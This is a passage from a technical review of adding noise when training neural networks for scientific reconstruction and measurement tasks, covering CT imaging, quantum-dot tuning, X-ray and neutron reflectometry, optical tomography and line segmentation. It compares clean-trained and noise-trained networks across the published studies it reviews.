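The second task simulated a CT scan with few X-ray views. The images were random arrangements of ellipses on a grid of 65,536 pixels, and the simulated scanner took 21,780 readings from 60 angles. A standard formula, filtered back-projection, turned the readings into a streaky image, and a U-Net removed the streaks. At 1% worst-case noise, the back-projected images contained almost invisible distortions. The U-Net trained on clean data made these distortions stronger, while the U-Net trained with noise produced clearly better images. A network trained on clean data treats every faint pattern in its input as either a streak or part of the object, because its training images contained nothing else.

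These two comparisons are the study's direct evidence about clean training, and they are small. The error curves describe a single digit, a 3, and the CT comparison consists of example images. Most of the study, which covers more than 25 networks, tests networks trained with noise. It compares them with total-variation minimisation, a classical method that looks for an image with few abrupt changes and has mathematical guarantees of stability. In every setting, at least some of the networks withstood worst-case noise as well as the classical method did, even though the team tuned that method to each noise level. Under random noise of medium or high strength, the networks did better than the classical method.

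Genzel and colleagues conclude that training with Gaussian noise seems to be enough to protect networks against other kinds of noise, including worst-case noise. On simulated one-dimensional signals, they also tested uniformly distributed noise and noise with only two possible values, with virtually the same results as for Gaussian noise. This is to be expected, because a network's output combines many readings, and their separate disturbances add up to nearly Gaussian noise. The experiment supports the conclusion for noise that is independent between readings and similar in size across them.

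They also tested whether the networks caused the errors that remained at high noise levels. At the highest levels of worst-case noise, the reconstructions from the ItNet trained on ellipse images contained ellipses that were not in the object. The classical method produced the same false ellipses when given the same disturbed measurement. The search had found a disturbance that any method would reconstruct as a real ellipse, so no change in training could have removed the error.

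Developers of fast magnetic resonance imaging often compute reference images from complete scans, then delete part of each scan to imitate a faster one. The remaining readings agree exactly with the reference image because both come from the same recording. Training on such pairs is therefore effectively noise-free, even though the scanner was noisy, and Genzel and colleagues suggest adding simulated noise in this case as well.

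They state several limits:

- The study covers networks that map measurements directly to images, and leaves out other approaches such as generative models.
- Nothing proves that the search found the worst possible disturbance, although it did find the blow-up at 15%.
- Overall error measures can miss small visual faults. The winning networks of a public magnetic resonance challenge had low errors and still lost tiny signs of disease that were rare in the data.
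- The results do not extend to classifiers. The team attached a digit classifier to each reconstruction method and could fool it at high enough noise, even when the digit in the image was still easy to read. This happened with the classical method too.

### How much noise to add

The same training noise can help a network at one noise level and harm it at another. Arteaga-Marrero, Iborra-Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Coarse Alignment and Cophasing of a Distributed-Aperture Telescope*, measured this trade-off for a telescope that combines light from several separate mirrors. Small misalignments change the interference pattern in the image. Their network estimates 12 numbers from one image: two tilts and a shift along the axis for each of four main mirrors.

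Each simulated image took about 1.2 minutes to compute, so the data set of 10,000 images took about 200 hours. Adding noisy copies enlarged it with little extra computation. The team trained five versions of the network, one on clean images only and the others also on noisy copies of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. The added noise was Gaussian, with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) between 20 and 40 decibels. If SNR is defined in the usual way, as a ratio of powers, the noise was between 10% and 1% of the signal's size. The team then tested all five versions on 1,000 new images with SNRs from 10 to 50 decibels, or noise of roughly 32% to 0.3%.

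The fully augmented network had the lowest errors below 20 decibels, and the network trained without noise had the lowest errors above 40 decibels. Between those levels, the best amount of augmentation depended on the noise level. At 40 decibels, adding noisy versions of about a quarter of the images worked best for all the quantities. At 20 decibels, full augmentation was best for tilt and 50% augmentation was best for shift.

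The error on clean test images rose steadily with the share of noisy images in the training data. For one of the tilts, the typical error rose 19%, from 1.44 microradians with no noisy images to 1.71 with 50%. Training time rose from 2.4 hours with no augmentation to 18.9 hours with full augmentation. In principle, a network could avoid losing accuracy on clean images by estimating the noise in each image, for example from its dark areas, and adjusting its response. The results suggest that this network did so only partly, if at all. Training the neutron-scattering networks at noise 0.05 similarly raised their error on clean test spectra from 0.6% to 1.8%.

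In one of the laser–plasma experiments, however, training noise improved accuracy on clean test data. Rodimkov and colleagues made five copies of each training spectrum with 2% noise, relative to the value at each frequency, and the errors on clean spectra fell by about 15% (from 3.8% to 3.2% for the phase, for example). Two differences from the telescope study may explain this. The noise was small, and it resembled irregular fluctuations already present in the "clean" plasma spectra, which arise because the simulation starts its particles with random velocities and the process is chaotic. The telescope images come from a deterministic optical calculation and contain no such fluctuations.

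### Which kind of noise to add

*Approaching the Inverse Neutron Scattering Problem with Neural Networks* also tests what happens when the training noise has the wrong form. Real neutron data contain counting noise, so the team replaced the Gaussian noise with a simplified imitation of the measurement:

1. Blur each wave's energy to imitate the limited resolution of the instrument, and divide the result into 126 energy bins.
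2. Draw a random neutron count for each bin from a Poisson distribution. The average count is proportional to the signal and to an exposure T, which stands for measuring time.
3. Add a random background count and subtract the background's average.
4. Recover each wave's energy and intensity from the bins around its position.

The team tested two networks on these data, one trained with Gaussian noise at 0.05 and the other trained on data from the new procedure at the same exposure as the test. The table gives average relative errors on randomly chosen magnets.

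| Training noise | Exact input | T = 1,000 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.6% | 16.9% | 17.2% |
| Matching counting noise | 0.9% | 2.2% | 3.9% |

Cutting the exposure from 1,000 to 100 makes the relative counting noise about three times larger, but the error of the network trained with Gaussian noise rose only from 16.9% to 17.2%. If counting noise had caused most of the error, it should have grown more. These results support a somewhat different reading from the team's conclusion that the training noise must reproduce the statistical structure of the measurement.

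A more likely cause is the distortion introduced by steps 1 and 4, which the exact input in the first column skips. When two waves have similar energies, their blurred peaks overlap, and the recovery procedure assigns each bin to the nearer wave. This pushes the two estimated energies apart at any exposure. The retrained network could learn to correct this distortion because its training data included it. If so, the experiment shows the benefit of simulating a systematic error at least as much as that of choosing Poisson over Gaussian noise. A test with blurring and binning but no random counts would separate the two effects.

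This also resolves an apparent conflict with Genzel and colleagues, who found that Gaussian training noise protected against other types. The other types they tested left the average reading unchanged and affected all readings alike. In the neutron data, the errors in energy and intensity come from the same counts, faint waves are affected most, and some of the errors repeat. The simulated test is also easier than a real one because step 4 looks for each wave around its true energy, which an experimenter would not know.

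*Learning Hamiltonians for solid-state quantum simulators* uses more irregular noise. A network uses maps of electrical conductance to estimate seven parameters of a simulated chain of three quantum dots, which are tiny regions of a semiconductor that each hold a few electrons. The team imitated drifting voltages by shifting the lines of each map by 0.2% to 2% of the voltage range, and added up to three sudden jumps of 0.5% to 5%. They then added independent noise of 0.5% to 3% of the largest conductance, and noise of 0.2% to 2% that was correlated between neighbouring lines.

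A network trained on 10,000 clean maps was less accurate on these noisy maps, but its accuracy recovered after the team added 10,000 noisy maps to its training data. The study presents the errors as colour maps without a summary number, so the size of the recovery is hard to compare with the other results. The team says that success requires the noise in the real device to be well characterised.

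In a separate test, the team varied properties of the dots that the network's physical model treated as fixed, such as the strength of the superconducting effect on each dot and the influence of each electrode on neighbouring dots. The strongest variations raised the error to about five times the clean level. These variations stay constant while a device is measured, so they act as systematic errors. The team did not test whether training on varied devices would reduce these errors.

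### Stability without noise in training

A method can also resist noise without having been trained on it. In *Untrained CNN and coefficient-space regularization for joint reconstruction in photoacoustic tomography*, Borzì, Dey and Roy (2026) simulated photoacoustic tomography, in which a light pulse warms tissue, the tissue gives off sound, and detectors around the edge record it. The task is to recover the initial pressure, which shows where the light was absorbed, and the speed of sound at each point.

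Their method passes the recordings through convolutional filters with random weights that never change, and averages neighbouring outputs. Only the last step is fitted to data. It is a linear map from the resulting features to the pressure image, and it comes from ridge regression, which minimises

‖ZW − B‖² + λ‖W‖².

Each row of Z holds the features of one training example, B holds the correct answers, W holds the weights to be found, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The team fitted W to 4,000 noise-free simulations with λ = 100, then added Gaussian noise to the recordings of 1,000 test cases. Like Genzel and colleagues, they defined the noise level as the total size of the noise relative to that of the recording.

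At 10% noise, the R² for the pressure image, the share of its variation that the method captures, fell from 0.9247 to 0.9246, and the average relative error rose from 0.2462 to 0.2463. Independent errors add as squares, so the noise's contribution can be separated from the 25% error on clean data. It is about √(0.24634² − 0.24616²), or roughly 0.009. So noise at 10% of the recording added an error of less than 1% of the image's size. The figure is nearly the same for a smooth test object that the method reconstructed much more accurately, where the error rose from 0.038 to 0.039.

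Ridge regression has a direct link to noise augmentation. Suppose we drop the penalty and instead add independent noise of variance σ² to every feature during fitting. Averaged over the noise, the squared error for M training examples becomes

‖ZW − B‖² + Mσ²‖W‖².

This is the same expression with λ = Mσ², the linear case of Bishop's result that adding noise penalizes steepness. For λ = 100 and M = 4,000, σ is about 0.16. The photoacoustic method was therefore in effect trained with noise added to its features instead of its raw input.

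Training on clean data makes a method fragile only if nothing else limits how strongly it responds to changes that the data never contained. Adding noise during training is one way to impose such a limit. Other forms of regularization, as such constraints are called, do not always suffice. The telescope network of Arteaga-Marrero and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off a quarter of a layer's units during training to prevent overfitting, but still needed noisy training images to do well at low SNR.

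The photoacoustic experiment does not show how much of the stability came from the ridge penalty, because averaging neighbouring outputs also cancels independent noise and Borzì and colleagues did not test the method without the penalty. They compared the method with a version whose filters were trained in the usual way, but only on clean data, where that version had a much larger error of 0.585. They did not search for worst-case noise.

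### Noise added to the answers

Horie, Yajima and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a neural network predicting signals for time-domain diffuse optical tomography*, added noise to a neural network's training targets, whereas noise is usually added to the inputs. Diffuse optical tomography sends pulses of near-infrared light into tissue and records the light that comes back, to find bleeding or tumours. Their network replaces the slow forward calculation by predicting the signals at eight detectors over time from the position, depth and radius of a light-absorbing sphere. The team copied each of their 640 simulations ten times and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the signals, leaving the three input numbers exact.

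Noise in the targets, unlike noise in the input, does not penalize steepness. If f is the prediction, t the clean target and n the noise, the average of (f − t − n)² is (f − t)² + σ². The constant σ² does not depend on the network, so with unlimited fresh noise, the best network would be exactly the same as without noise.

The network trained on noisy targets nevertheless did better. Its largest loss on 100 test simulations was 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, about 2.5 times smaller than that of the network trained on clean targets. Since the loss is summed over 16 signals, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.004 per value instead of 0.007. Horie and colleagues attribute the gain to the larger and more varied training set. But both networks trained for 500 epochs in batches of eight, so the one with ten times the data also received 400,000 weight updates instead of 40,000. A control trained on ten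 clean copies of each simulation would show whether the noise helped.

The predicted signals also showed small fluctuations, typically no larger than the added noise, which Horie and colleagues suggest may come from the noisy training data. With only ten fixed copies, the mean of the noisy targets still contains random errors of about 0.01/√10, or 0.003, and a flexible network can learn them as if they were part of the signal. The network has no constraint that makes its output smooth over time, so these errors can appear as jagged lines. Adding fresh noise at every epoch or using clean targets would remove this effect.

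The network in the quantum-dot study learns without labels. A fixed physical calculation converts the network's seven estimated parameters back into conductance maps, and training reduces the difference between these and the input maps. A noisy input is therefore also a noisy target. The calculation can produce only noise-free maps, so its output cannot contain random speckle. A shift caused by drifting voltage could still make the estimates less accurate, because the network may be able to reproduce the shift by changing the parameters.

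A trained network gives the same output every time for the same input, so the fluctuations it learns from noisy targets act as a systematic error. This error had little effect in the optical study. When the network was used to work backwards from signals to the absorbing sphere in two test cases, it located the sphere accurately and estimated its radius to within about 0.03 to 0.06 cm, for true radii of 0.37 and 0.44 cm.

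## Tests on labelled laboratory measurements

Laboratory measurements contain disturbances that a simulation may leave out, such as drifting sensors, slightly tilted samples and physics missing from the forward model. If researchers know the correct answers for a set of measurements, they can train one network with added noise and another without it, then compare their errors on the same real data. This is the most direct way to measure how much the added noise helps.

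The labels are the weak point of these tests. The GABA team mixed its test solutions to known recipes, so its labels did not depend on anyone's reading of the spectra. Most fields have no such test objects, so people label each measurement by inspecting it or fitting a physical model to it. They make mistakes, disagree about unclear cases and leave out data they cannot read. Two 2022 studies, one on quantum dots and one on thin films, used measurements labelled in these ways to compare the effects of different training noise. Work in both fields from 2025 and 2026 shows some limits of their results.

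### Quantum dots and charge stability diagrams

Researchers hope to use the spins of electrons in quantum dots as the basic units of a quantum computer. Voltages on small metal electrodes, called gates, create the dots. Devices differ slightly, so someone has to adjust each device's voltages until the right dots form, and laboratories want to automate this.

Experimenters tune quantum dots mainly by using a charge stability diagram. They sweep two gate voltages and record the current through a charge sensor next to the dots. The current changes abruptly when an electron enters a dot, leaves one or moves between two. On a plot with one voltage on each axis, these changes form transition lines. A single dot produces roughly parallel lines whose slope shows whether the dot is on the left, in the centre or on the right. Two dots produce two sets of lines that cross and divide the diagram into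 cells. A network that tunes a device therefore has to distinguish five states, which are no dot, left dot, central dot, right dot and double dot.

Ziegler, McJunkin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Autotuning of Noisy Quantum Dot Devices*, gave their networks the gradient of the sensor signal, meaning its change from one pixel to the next, which makes transition lines stand out but also brings out noise. White noise differs at every pixel, so it produces scattered specks. They simulated 1/f noise by adding waves with random phases and amplitudes inversely proportional to their frequencies. This noise is easier to mistake for a transition line, because its strong, slow waves form broad patches whose edges can look like connected streaks. In clean diagrams, every such streak is a transition, so a network trained only on them may misread the noise as one.

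The team also simulated three effects specific to these devices:

- Sensor jumps occur when an electron hops into or out of a defect near the sensor. The reading shifts suddenly, which creates a large false gradient.
- Dot jumps come from the same process near a dot, and they distort the transition lines themselves.
- The Coulomb peak effect arises because the sensor responds unevenly. At some voltages its response is nearly flat, and real transitions fade.

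### Accuracy with and without simulated noise

The clean training set had about 16,000 simulated diagrams. For each type of noise, the team made a set of the same size from the same simulated devices. They trained 20 networks per condition because random starting weights and random batches of data can change the results.

The real data were 756 diagrams from two devices. Two team members labelled every diagram and settled disagreements with the researcher who had collected the data. The networks never trained on real diagrams, but the team used 214 from the first device to tune the strength of the simulated noise in the training data, starting with values that looked realistic and then searching for values that improved accuracy on them. The final test used the remaining 542 diagrams, 371 from the first device and 171 from the second.

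Networks trained on clean diagrams were right on 93.6% of simulated diagrams and 48.7% of real ones. The table gives the average accuracy on the real test images, with the standard deviation across the 20 networks.

| Training data | Accuracy on measurements | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 48.7% | 5.5 |
| Clean, with extreme values removed by a threshold | 51.9% | 3.6 |
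| 1/f noise | 66.4% | 7.8 |
| White noise | 66.6% | 8.7 |
| Sensor jumps | 70.4% | 8.7 |
| 1/f noise, white noise, sensor jumps and dot jumps | 91.6% | 0.8 |
| The same four types, redesigned network | 95.0% | 0.9 |

Dot jumps and the Coulomb peak effect did not help on their own, and dot jumps seemed to reduce accuracy. Thresholding the data, a common way to suppress noise, added only about three percentage points to the accuracy of the network trained on clean simulations. It made no significant difference to the redesigned network (95.8%).

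The standard deviations support the mathematical explanation of the failure. The accuracy of the clean-trained networks had a standard deviation of 0.9 points on simulated diagrams and 5.5 points on real ones. A larger spread on real diagrams is expected if clean training leaves the networks' response to noise largely to chance. Ziegler and colleagues show two clean-trained networks' analyses of the same real image, one somewhat correct and the other strongly wrong, and attribute the difference largely to luck. Adding a single type of noise raised the average accuracy, but only the combination of noise types made the networks more consistent.

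Between the 70.4% and 91.6% results, the range of noise strengths and the size of the training set changed as well as the number of noise types. In the single-type sets, the noise settings varied by only about 1%, so all the images were about equally noisy. In the combined set, the noise strength varied widely, with an average 1.5 times the tuned value, and there were many more images, about 115,000. Training a network on 115,000 clean images would have shown how much the size mattered.

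Redesigning the network accounts for the last 3.4 points. The team had chosen the network's structure using clean simulations. When they repeated the search with noisy simulations, the best network had about 123,000 adjustable weights instead of 8,000. So a network designed on clean data can be too small for noisy data. Ziegler and colleagues note that in earlier work on a different measurement, the current through the dots, the same three noise types helped, but not significantly.

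### Speckled maps

The team also examined where in a diagram the errors occurred. They moved a 60 by 60 millivolt window over two large scans, one pixel at a time, and coloured each position by the network's prediction. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so the prediction should change only near a real boundary between states.

The network trained on clean simulations produced speckled maps of both scans. In one, it predicted "double dot" at random points throughout a central-dot region. In the other, its predictions switched between right dot and double dot. The errors were most common where the transition lines were unclear. The network trained with noise produced much steadier maps, and its predictions were mixed mostly at real boundaries, though it still got some areas wrong. Speckled errors can also break up a line or a blood vessel in an image.

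Speckle matters for automatic tuning because the program treats a mixture of two states as a sign that a boundary is near. A network that misreads noise produces the same mixture in the middle of a region, which can send the program in the wrong direction.

### Rejecting poor data before analysis

Noise augmentation cannot make every measurement readable, so Ziegler and colleagues added a second network that checks data quality first. They trained it on simulated diagrams, where they knew exactly how much noise each image contained:

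1. They varied the noise from zero to seven times the tuned level and recorded the error of a noise-trained state classifier.
2. They set a first limit where the average error had risen by 2.5% of its full range, and a second where it had risen by 50%. Each state had its own limits, because noise hides some patterns sooner than others.
3. They labelled each simulated image as high, moderate or low quality according to these limits, and trained the second network to predict the label.

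In the proposed system, the state classifier reads only diagrams rated high quality. A moderate rating leads to recalibration of the device, and a low rating stops the tuning. The team tested this quality check on all 756 real images, including those used to tune the noise.

| Quality rating | Images | Accuracy of the state classifier |
|---|---|---|
| High | 607 | 96.4% |
| Moderate | 135 | 91.9% |
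| Low | 14 | 69.3% |

The ratings follow the real difficulty of the images, although the low group is very small. The check flagged 149 images, or 20%. Based on the accuracies in the table, the classifier made about 37 errors, about 15 of them in flagged images. The check would therefore catch roughly 40% of the errors, and the rest would pass as high-quality data. On the two large scans, the flagged areas closely matched the areas that the classifier got wrong. In some of those areas, electrons moved too slowly or too quickly between regions, a problem that the simulations did not include.

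*Machine Learning for Charge State Characterization of Isolated Double Quantum Dots* describes a quality check trained on real data instead. Researchers at the quantum-computing company Diraq labelled 10,060 diagrams by hand as clean, unstable or unclear, because they considered drift and charge instability too hard to simulate faithfully. They tested the check on 2,407 diagrams from 16 devices not used in training. It passed 96% of the clean diagrams and wrongly passed 6.1% of the others. A second network then counted the transition lines. Its count was correct for 97.9% of the clean diagrams it received, compared with 95.3% of all the diagrams that a person could count. Fewer than a third of the test diagrams were clean, so a laboratory that used this check would have to repeat many measurements.

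Removing noisy measurements before choosing a test set also affects what a reported accuracy means. For *Reconstructing Quantum Dot Charge Stability Diagrams with Diffusion Models* (2026), experts labelled 4,000 diagrams as clean or noisy, and a classifier trained on these labels scored the remaining diagrams. The team kept 9,850 with clear lines and chose 20 of them by hand as a test set. This is a sensible way to collect good training images, but results on those 20 diagrams are weak evidence of performance on the noisy ones that the filter removed.

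### Newer tests on quantum-dot data

Díaz Moreno, Khalili and colleagues (2025), in *From Simulation to Experiment*, asked whether tests on simulated data can identify the best network for real data. They trained five kinds of network on simulated diagrams with white noise, 1/f noise and random jumps, and tested them on the same 756 labelled images. They also varied the input scaling (two methods) and the training-set size (five sizes), and trained 10 networks for each of the 50 combinations of network, scaling and size.

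The team ranked the 50 combinations on three test sets: new pieces of simulated diagrams, data from 50 simulated devices that were absent from training, and real images. The two simulated rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means the same order. The ranking on new pieces had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ranking on real images, and testing on new simulated devices did no better, at 0.46.

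A standard convolutional network did best on both simulated tests, but a U-Net and a mixture density network (which describes its input with overlapping bell curves) did better on real images, at least when the team scaled each image by its own mean and standard deviation. All the training data contained noise, so the experiment does not measure the benefit of adding it. It shows that a mismatch between simulated and real images remains even with several realistic kinds of noise, and that it affects some networks more than others.

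The 2022 study left open how much data-set size contributed to the jump from 70.4% to 91.6%. In this experiment, the convolutional network's accuracy on real images changed little as its training set grew from about 25,000 to 126,000 images. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the jump, although the smaller sets in the 2022 study were below this range.

Simulated training alone gave the Diraq line counter the much lower score of 61.4% mentioned earlier, although its more than 100,000 synthetic images included background gradients, interference stripes and measurement noise. Its count was within one line on 89.5% of real diagrams. Several differences from the 2022 study could explain the gap:

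- An exact count is harder than a choice among five states, because one missed line makes the answer wrong.
- The simulator drew lines as geometric shapes instead of calculating them from the physics of a device.
- The test covered 16 new devices, with different gate spacings and oxide thicknesses, while the 2022 test used two.
- Ziegler and colleagues tuned their noise on real labelled images.

No experiment separates these causes, so the 95.0% from 2022 does not show that realistic noise will close the gap in general.

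When the Diraq team trained the counter from scratch on 6,452 labelled real images, it reached 96.4%, slightly better than the 95.3% it reached when trained on simulations first and then on the same real images. With 5% of the labels, about 320 images, training from scratch gave 32.1% and training on simulations first gave 90.9%. A simulation that is not accurate enough to use alone can therefore still greatly reduce the labelling needed.

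The team could score the counter only on diagrams whose lines a person could count. Of the 2,407 test diagrams, 1,131 met this condition and had between zero and seven lines. The test therefore excluded many of the noisiest diagrams. The team also acknowledges that labelling thousands of images leads to mistakes and inconsistency, and it did not measure how often different people would agree.

### X-ray reflectivity and the best noise level

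X-ray reflectometry measures films that are too thin for ordinary microscopes. An X-ray beam strikes the film at a shallow angle, and a detector records the fraction reflected as the angle increases. This fraction is plotted against q, a quantity that grows with the angle. X-rays reflected from the top and bottom of the film alternately reinforce and cancel each other as q increases, which produces regular ripples in the curve, called Kiessig fringes.

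Greco and colleagues trained networks to read three properties from each curve:

- Thickness sets the spacing of the fringes, which is about 2π divided by the thickness. Thicker films have more closely spaced fringes.
- Roughness weakens the fringes, because an uneven surface blurs the reflection.
- Scattering length density measures how strongly the material scatters X-rays, which depends mainly on how densely its electrons are packed.

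The team trained 11 copies of the same network, each with a different noise level n, from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05. At level n, each intensity R became a random value between R(1 − n) and R(1 + n). Each network took 109 intensities as input and trained on 250,000 simulated curves, with fresh noise in every batch.

The real test set had 242 curves from nine organic films on silicon, measured at three synchrotrons (large facilities that produce intense X-rays) and on a laboratory instrument. A researcher had fitted each curve with a physical model, choosing starting values and limits by hand. These fits served as the correct answers.

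With no training noise, the average squared error was about 10⁻⁷ on simulated curves and about five orders of magnitude higher on measured ones. Part of this gap comes from errors in the labels rather than from noise. The simulated labels are exact, while Greco and colleagues estimate that the human fits used to label the measured curves are uncertain by at least 10%. If we scale each property to run from 0 to 1, a 10% error in a mid-range label adds 0.0025 to the squared error, which is 25,000 times the error on simulations, so even a perfect network would show a large gap.

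The comparison among the 11 networks is more informative, because all of them face the same labels. As training noise increased, the error on simulated curves rose steadily, but the error on measured curves fell until n reached 0.3 to 0.35 and then rose again. Imperfect labels need not move this minimum. If a label contains a random error ℓ that is unrelated to the network's own error, the average measured error is

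average of (f − t)² + average of ℓ²,

where f is the network's output and t the true value. The second term is the same for every network, so it raises the whole curve without changing which noise level is best.

A laboratory that relied on the simulated test would have trained the network without noise, the worst choice in the range for laboratory measurements. If the simulated test had included a fixed amount of realistic random noise, the network's error on it would have been lowest at a training noise level above zero, but that level would have suited only that random noise. Greco and colleagues reported the network's accuracy at n = 0.3 on the same 242 curves they had used to choose this level, so the figures are probably slightly optimistic. The median errors were 7.1% for thickness, 12.4% for roughness and 6.8% for scattering length density.

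### Why the best level differs from the measurement noise

The earlier mathematical analysis suggested that training noise should match the noise in the measurements, but it assumes that random noise is the only difference between simulated and real data. To check whether the best training noise followed the measurement noise, Greco and colleagues estimated each measured curve's total deviation from its human fit and divided the curves into four groups, with deviations from about 0.1 to 0.5. The best training noise stayed nearly the same across the groups instead of rising with the deviation, and was slightly lower in the group with the largest deviations.

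The team attributes most of the deviation to systematic errors, because the physical model did not describe the samples perfectly. The added noise made the networks less sensitive to these errors, even though it did not resemble them. This fits Bishop's result that training with noise penalises steep responses, which should help against any small unexpected change in the input.

Independent noise also has to be fairly large to provide this protection, because a network can average much of it away. Uniform noise of up to ±30% has a standard deviation of about 17% at each point, but it changes the average of 109 points by only about 1.7%, which is less than the effect of a distortion that raises every point by 2%. But too much training noise hides the fringes and leads to shrinkage.

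The best level therefore depends on the instrument, the samples and the flaws in the physical model. A level of 0.3 suits thin organic films on silicon, measured and processed in this way. Greco and colleagues expect the general pattern to hold elsewhere, but say that data with very different errors or much more random noise might need a different level.

### A misaligned film that noise training did not rescue

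One further measurement shows a systematic error that the noise added during training did not represent. The film was about 690 Å (69 nm) thick, but the network, trained at the recommended noise level, estimated 537 Å. Greco and colleagues suspected that a slight misalignment had shifted the curve sideways.

A film this thick has fringes about 0.009 Å⁻¹ apart. The shift the team eventually found was 0.00052 Å⁻¹, about 6% of that spacing, which corresponds to an error of roughly 0.004 degrees in the beam's angle. Where the curve is steep, even this small shift changes the intensity noticeably, and neighbouring points change together. Noise drawn independently at each point almost never produces this pattern.

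The team corrected the error after training, using the network's speed:

1. Shift the measured curve sideways by a small random amount.
2. Run the network on the shifted curve.
3. Simulate the curve that a film with the predicted properties would produce.
4. Compare this simulation with the measured curve.
5. Repeat 1,000 times and keep the shift that gives the closest match.

| | Thickness (Å) | Roughness (Å) | Scattering length density (10⁻⁶ Å⁻²) |
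|---|---|---|---|
| Human fit | 688.3 | 27.1 | 10.5 |
| Network alone | 536.7 | 30.3 | 11.2 |
| Network after the shift | 690.8 | 31.0 | 11.0 |
| Network after the shift, then a standard fit | 690.5 | 27.5 | 10.8 |

The correction does not need a human label, because the forward model checks each answer against the measurement. Making the variants with Gaussian noise instead of shifts worked much less well, since noise destroys information that a shift mostly preserves. Applying the shift search to the 242 test curves slightly reduced the average errors, which suggests that many of those curves were also a little misaligned.

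More recent work from the same group in Tübingen also estimates some features of the measurement. The networks in *Compositional neural networks for multimodal X-ray and neutron scattering inversion* return a range of possible answers instead of one, and these can include each curve's background level and intensity scale as well as the properties of the film.

### Errors in the labels

The human fits used the same physical thin-film model that had generated the training curves. If that model leaves something out, the researcher's fit and the network's answer can be wrong in the same way, and comparing them will not expose the error. Such a shared error makes the network look more accurate than it is, whereas random labelling errors make a good network look less accurate.

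In *Fast and reliable probabilistic reflectometry inversion with prior-amortized neural posterior estimation*, Starostin, Dax and colleagues (2025) found evidence that human fits can miss the best solution. They analysed 208 measured curves, which had published manual fits, from three experiments that recorded the growth of an organic film. Their network proposes many possible films for each curve, and a simulation is used to weight each film by how well it matches the data. As a check, they also applied this weighting to films drawn at random from the allowed range. The two methods agreed, but the manual fits deviated from the solutions that best matched the data, even though the researchers already knew most of the samples' properties.

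The closest fit to a measured curve can also be wrong. Starostin and colleagues compared a realistic film with one that had an implausibly thick oxide layer, and found that the implausible film made one measured curve more than a million times as probable. Only prior knowledge of the sample ruled it out. A human label can therefore contain information that the curve lacks, so replacing human fits with automatic ones would not necessarily improve a test set.

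In *Towards machine-learning-based on-the-fly analysis of neutron reflectometry*, Rentzsch, Munteanu and colleagues (2026) compared a simulation-trained network with a conventional fitting program during an experiment at the Institut Laue–Langevin, a neutron research centre in Grenoble. They heated a two-layer film and recorded 100 curves in under seven hours. Before each prediction, they removed any point whose uncertainty was more than 30% of its intensity, because such points could mislead the network.

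In one example, the network estimated the top layer's thickness as 724.8 Å, within 1% of the conventional fit's 731.3 Å. Its roughness estimates were much less accurate, at 16.1 Å for the top surface (10.6 Å in the fit) and 44.4 Å for the boundary between the layers (35.7 Å in the fit). A short standard fit that started from the network's estimates and used all the points, including the uncertain ones, brought all three values into agreement with the conventional fit within the stated uncertainties.

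Some of this agreement is expected, since both final answers come from fitting the same model to the same data. For example, the team omitted the thin natural oxide layer on the silicon from both analyses because they expected it to have little effect. If that omission distorted the results, it would distort both, and the comparison would not show it.

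## Images of lines, stripes and vessels: how noise breaks a continuous output

The thin-film networks return a few numbers for each curve, so a laboratory can judge them by the size of their errors. A network that traces blood vessels, or maps a property across a sample, returns thousands or millions of values, so the location of its errors matters too. One wrong pixel in empty background is harmless, but one in the middle of a thin vessel cuts the vessel in two. A biologist who counts vessels or measures their lengths can get a badly wrong answer from an image that is almost entirely correct.

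Noise breaks continuous outputs in two ways. When a network sorts pixels into categories (segmentation), noise moves single pixels into a different category. When a program estimates a physical quantity at each point of a map, noise can give neighbouring points different solutions that fit the data almost equally well.

### Pixels that cross a threshold

A segmentation network usually gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into "line" or "background". Noise can lower a line pixel's score below the threshold, which leaves a gap, or raise the score of a pixel between two lines above the threshold, which creates a false bridge.

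Take a line 200 pixels long and one pixel wide, and suppose the network misses each pixel independently with a probability of 2%. The line stays whole only if all 200 pixels survive, which has a probability of

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8%.

The network classifies 98% of the line's pixels correctly, but its errors leave about four gaps on average, which split the line into about five pieces. Errors in the background can also join separate lines. If a one-pixel-wide strip of background separates two parallel lines, and each of the strip's 200 pixels has a 2% chance of being mistaken for line, the two lines merge about 98% of the time.

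Thin structures break most easily. A line three pixels wide breaks only where the network misses all three pixels across its width, so it stays unbroken about 99.8% of the time (counting pixels that touch at a corner as connected). Real errors are rarely independent, because neighbouring pixels share much of the same input. If the missed pixels came in runs of ten, the thin line would have only 0.4 gaps on average and would stay unbroken about two times in three, but each gap would be longer and harder to repair.

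Clean training encourages this kind of failure because, in many clean images, the brightness of a single pixel is enough to classify it. A network can therefore reach a low training error with something close to a brightness threshold. Suppose the line has brightness 1, the background 0 and the threshold 0.5. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.24 then produces the 2% miss rate. Averaging four neighbouring pixels along the line would halve the noise and cut the miss rate to about 0.002%, and the line would stay unbroken more than 99% of the time. As with the two detectors in the mathematical analysis, training favours averaging only when the examples are noisy.

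### Neighbouring points that settle on different solutions

A classifier that processed each window separately produced the speckled state maps of quantum dots. Maps of continuous quantities can also be speckled, even when the program fits a correct physical model at every point.

Diffusion magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which measures how water moves through tissue, is a well-studied case. A program fits a model of nerve fibres to the signal from each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. *Rotationally-invariant mapping of scalar and orientational metrics of neuronal microstructure* (2016) shows mathematically that the first few terms of the signal leave two narrow "trenches" of parameter values that fit almost equally well, so the program has to choose between the two trenches for every voxel.

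As a simplified example, suppose the only candidates for some property are 1 and 3, their predicted signals differ by a total distance d, and the noise has a standard deviation σ. Choosing the closer fit gives the wrong value with probability Φ(−d/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 2% for d = 4σ and 31% for d = σ. In the second case, nearly a third of the voxels in a uniform piece of tissue with a true value of 1 are assigned a value of 3.

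For a neural network trained on noisy examples to minimise squared error, the best output is instead the average of the two candidates, weighted by their probabilities. If both are equally common in training and d = σ, its output averages about 1.8 where the truth is 1 and about 2.2 where the truth is 3. The map looks much smoother but loses most of the contrast between the two kinds of tissue. This is the shrinkage described earlier, caused here by uncertainty between two separate answers.

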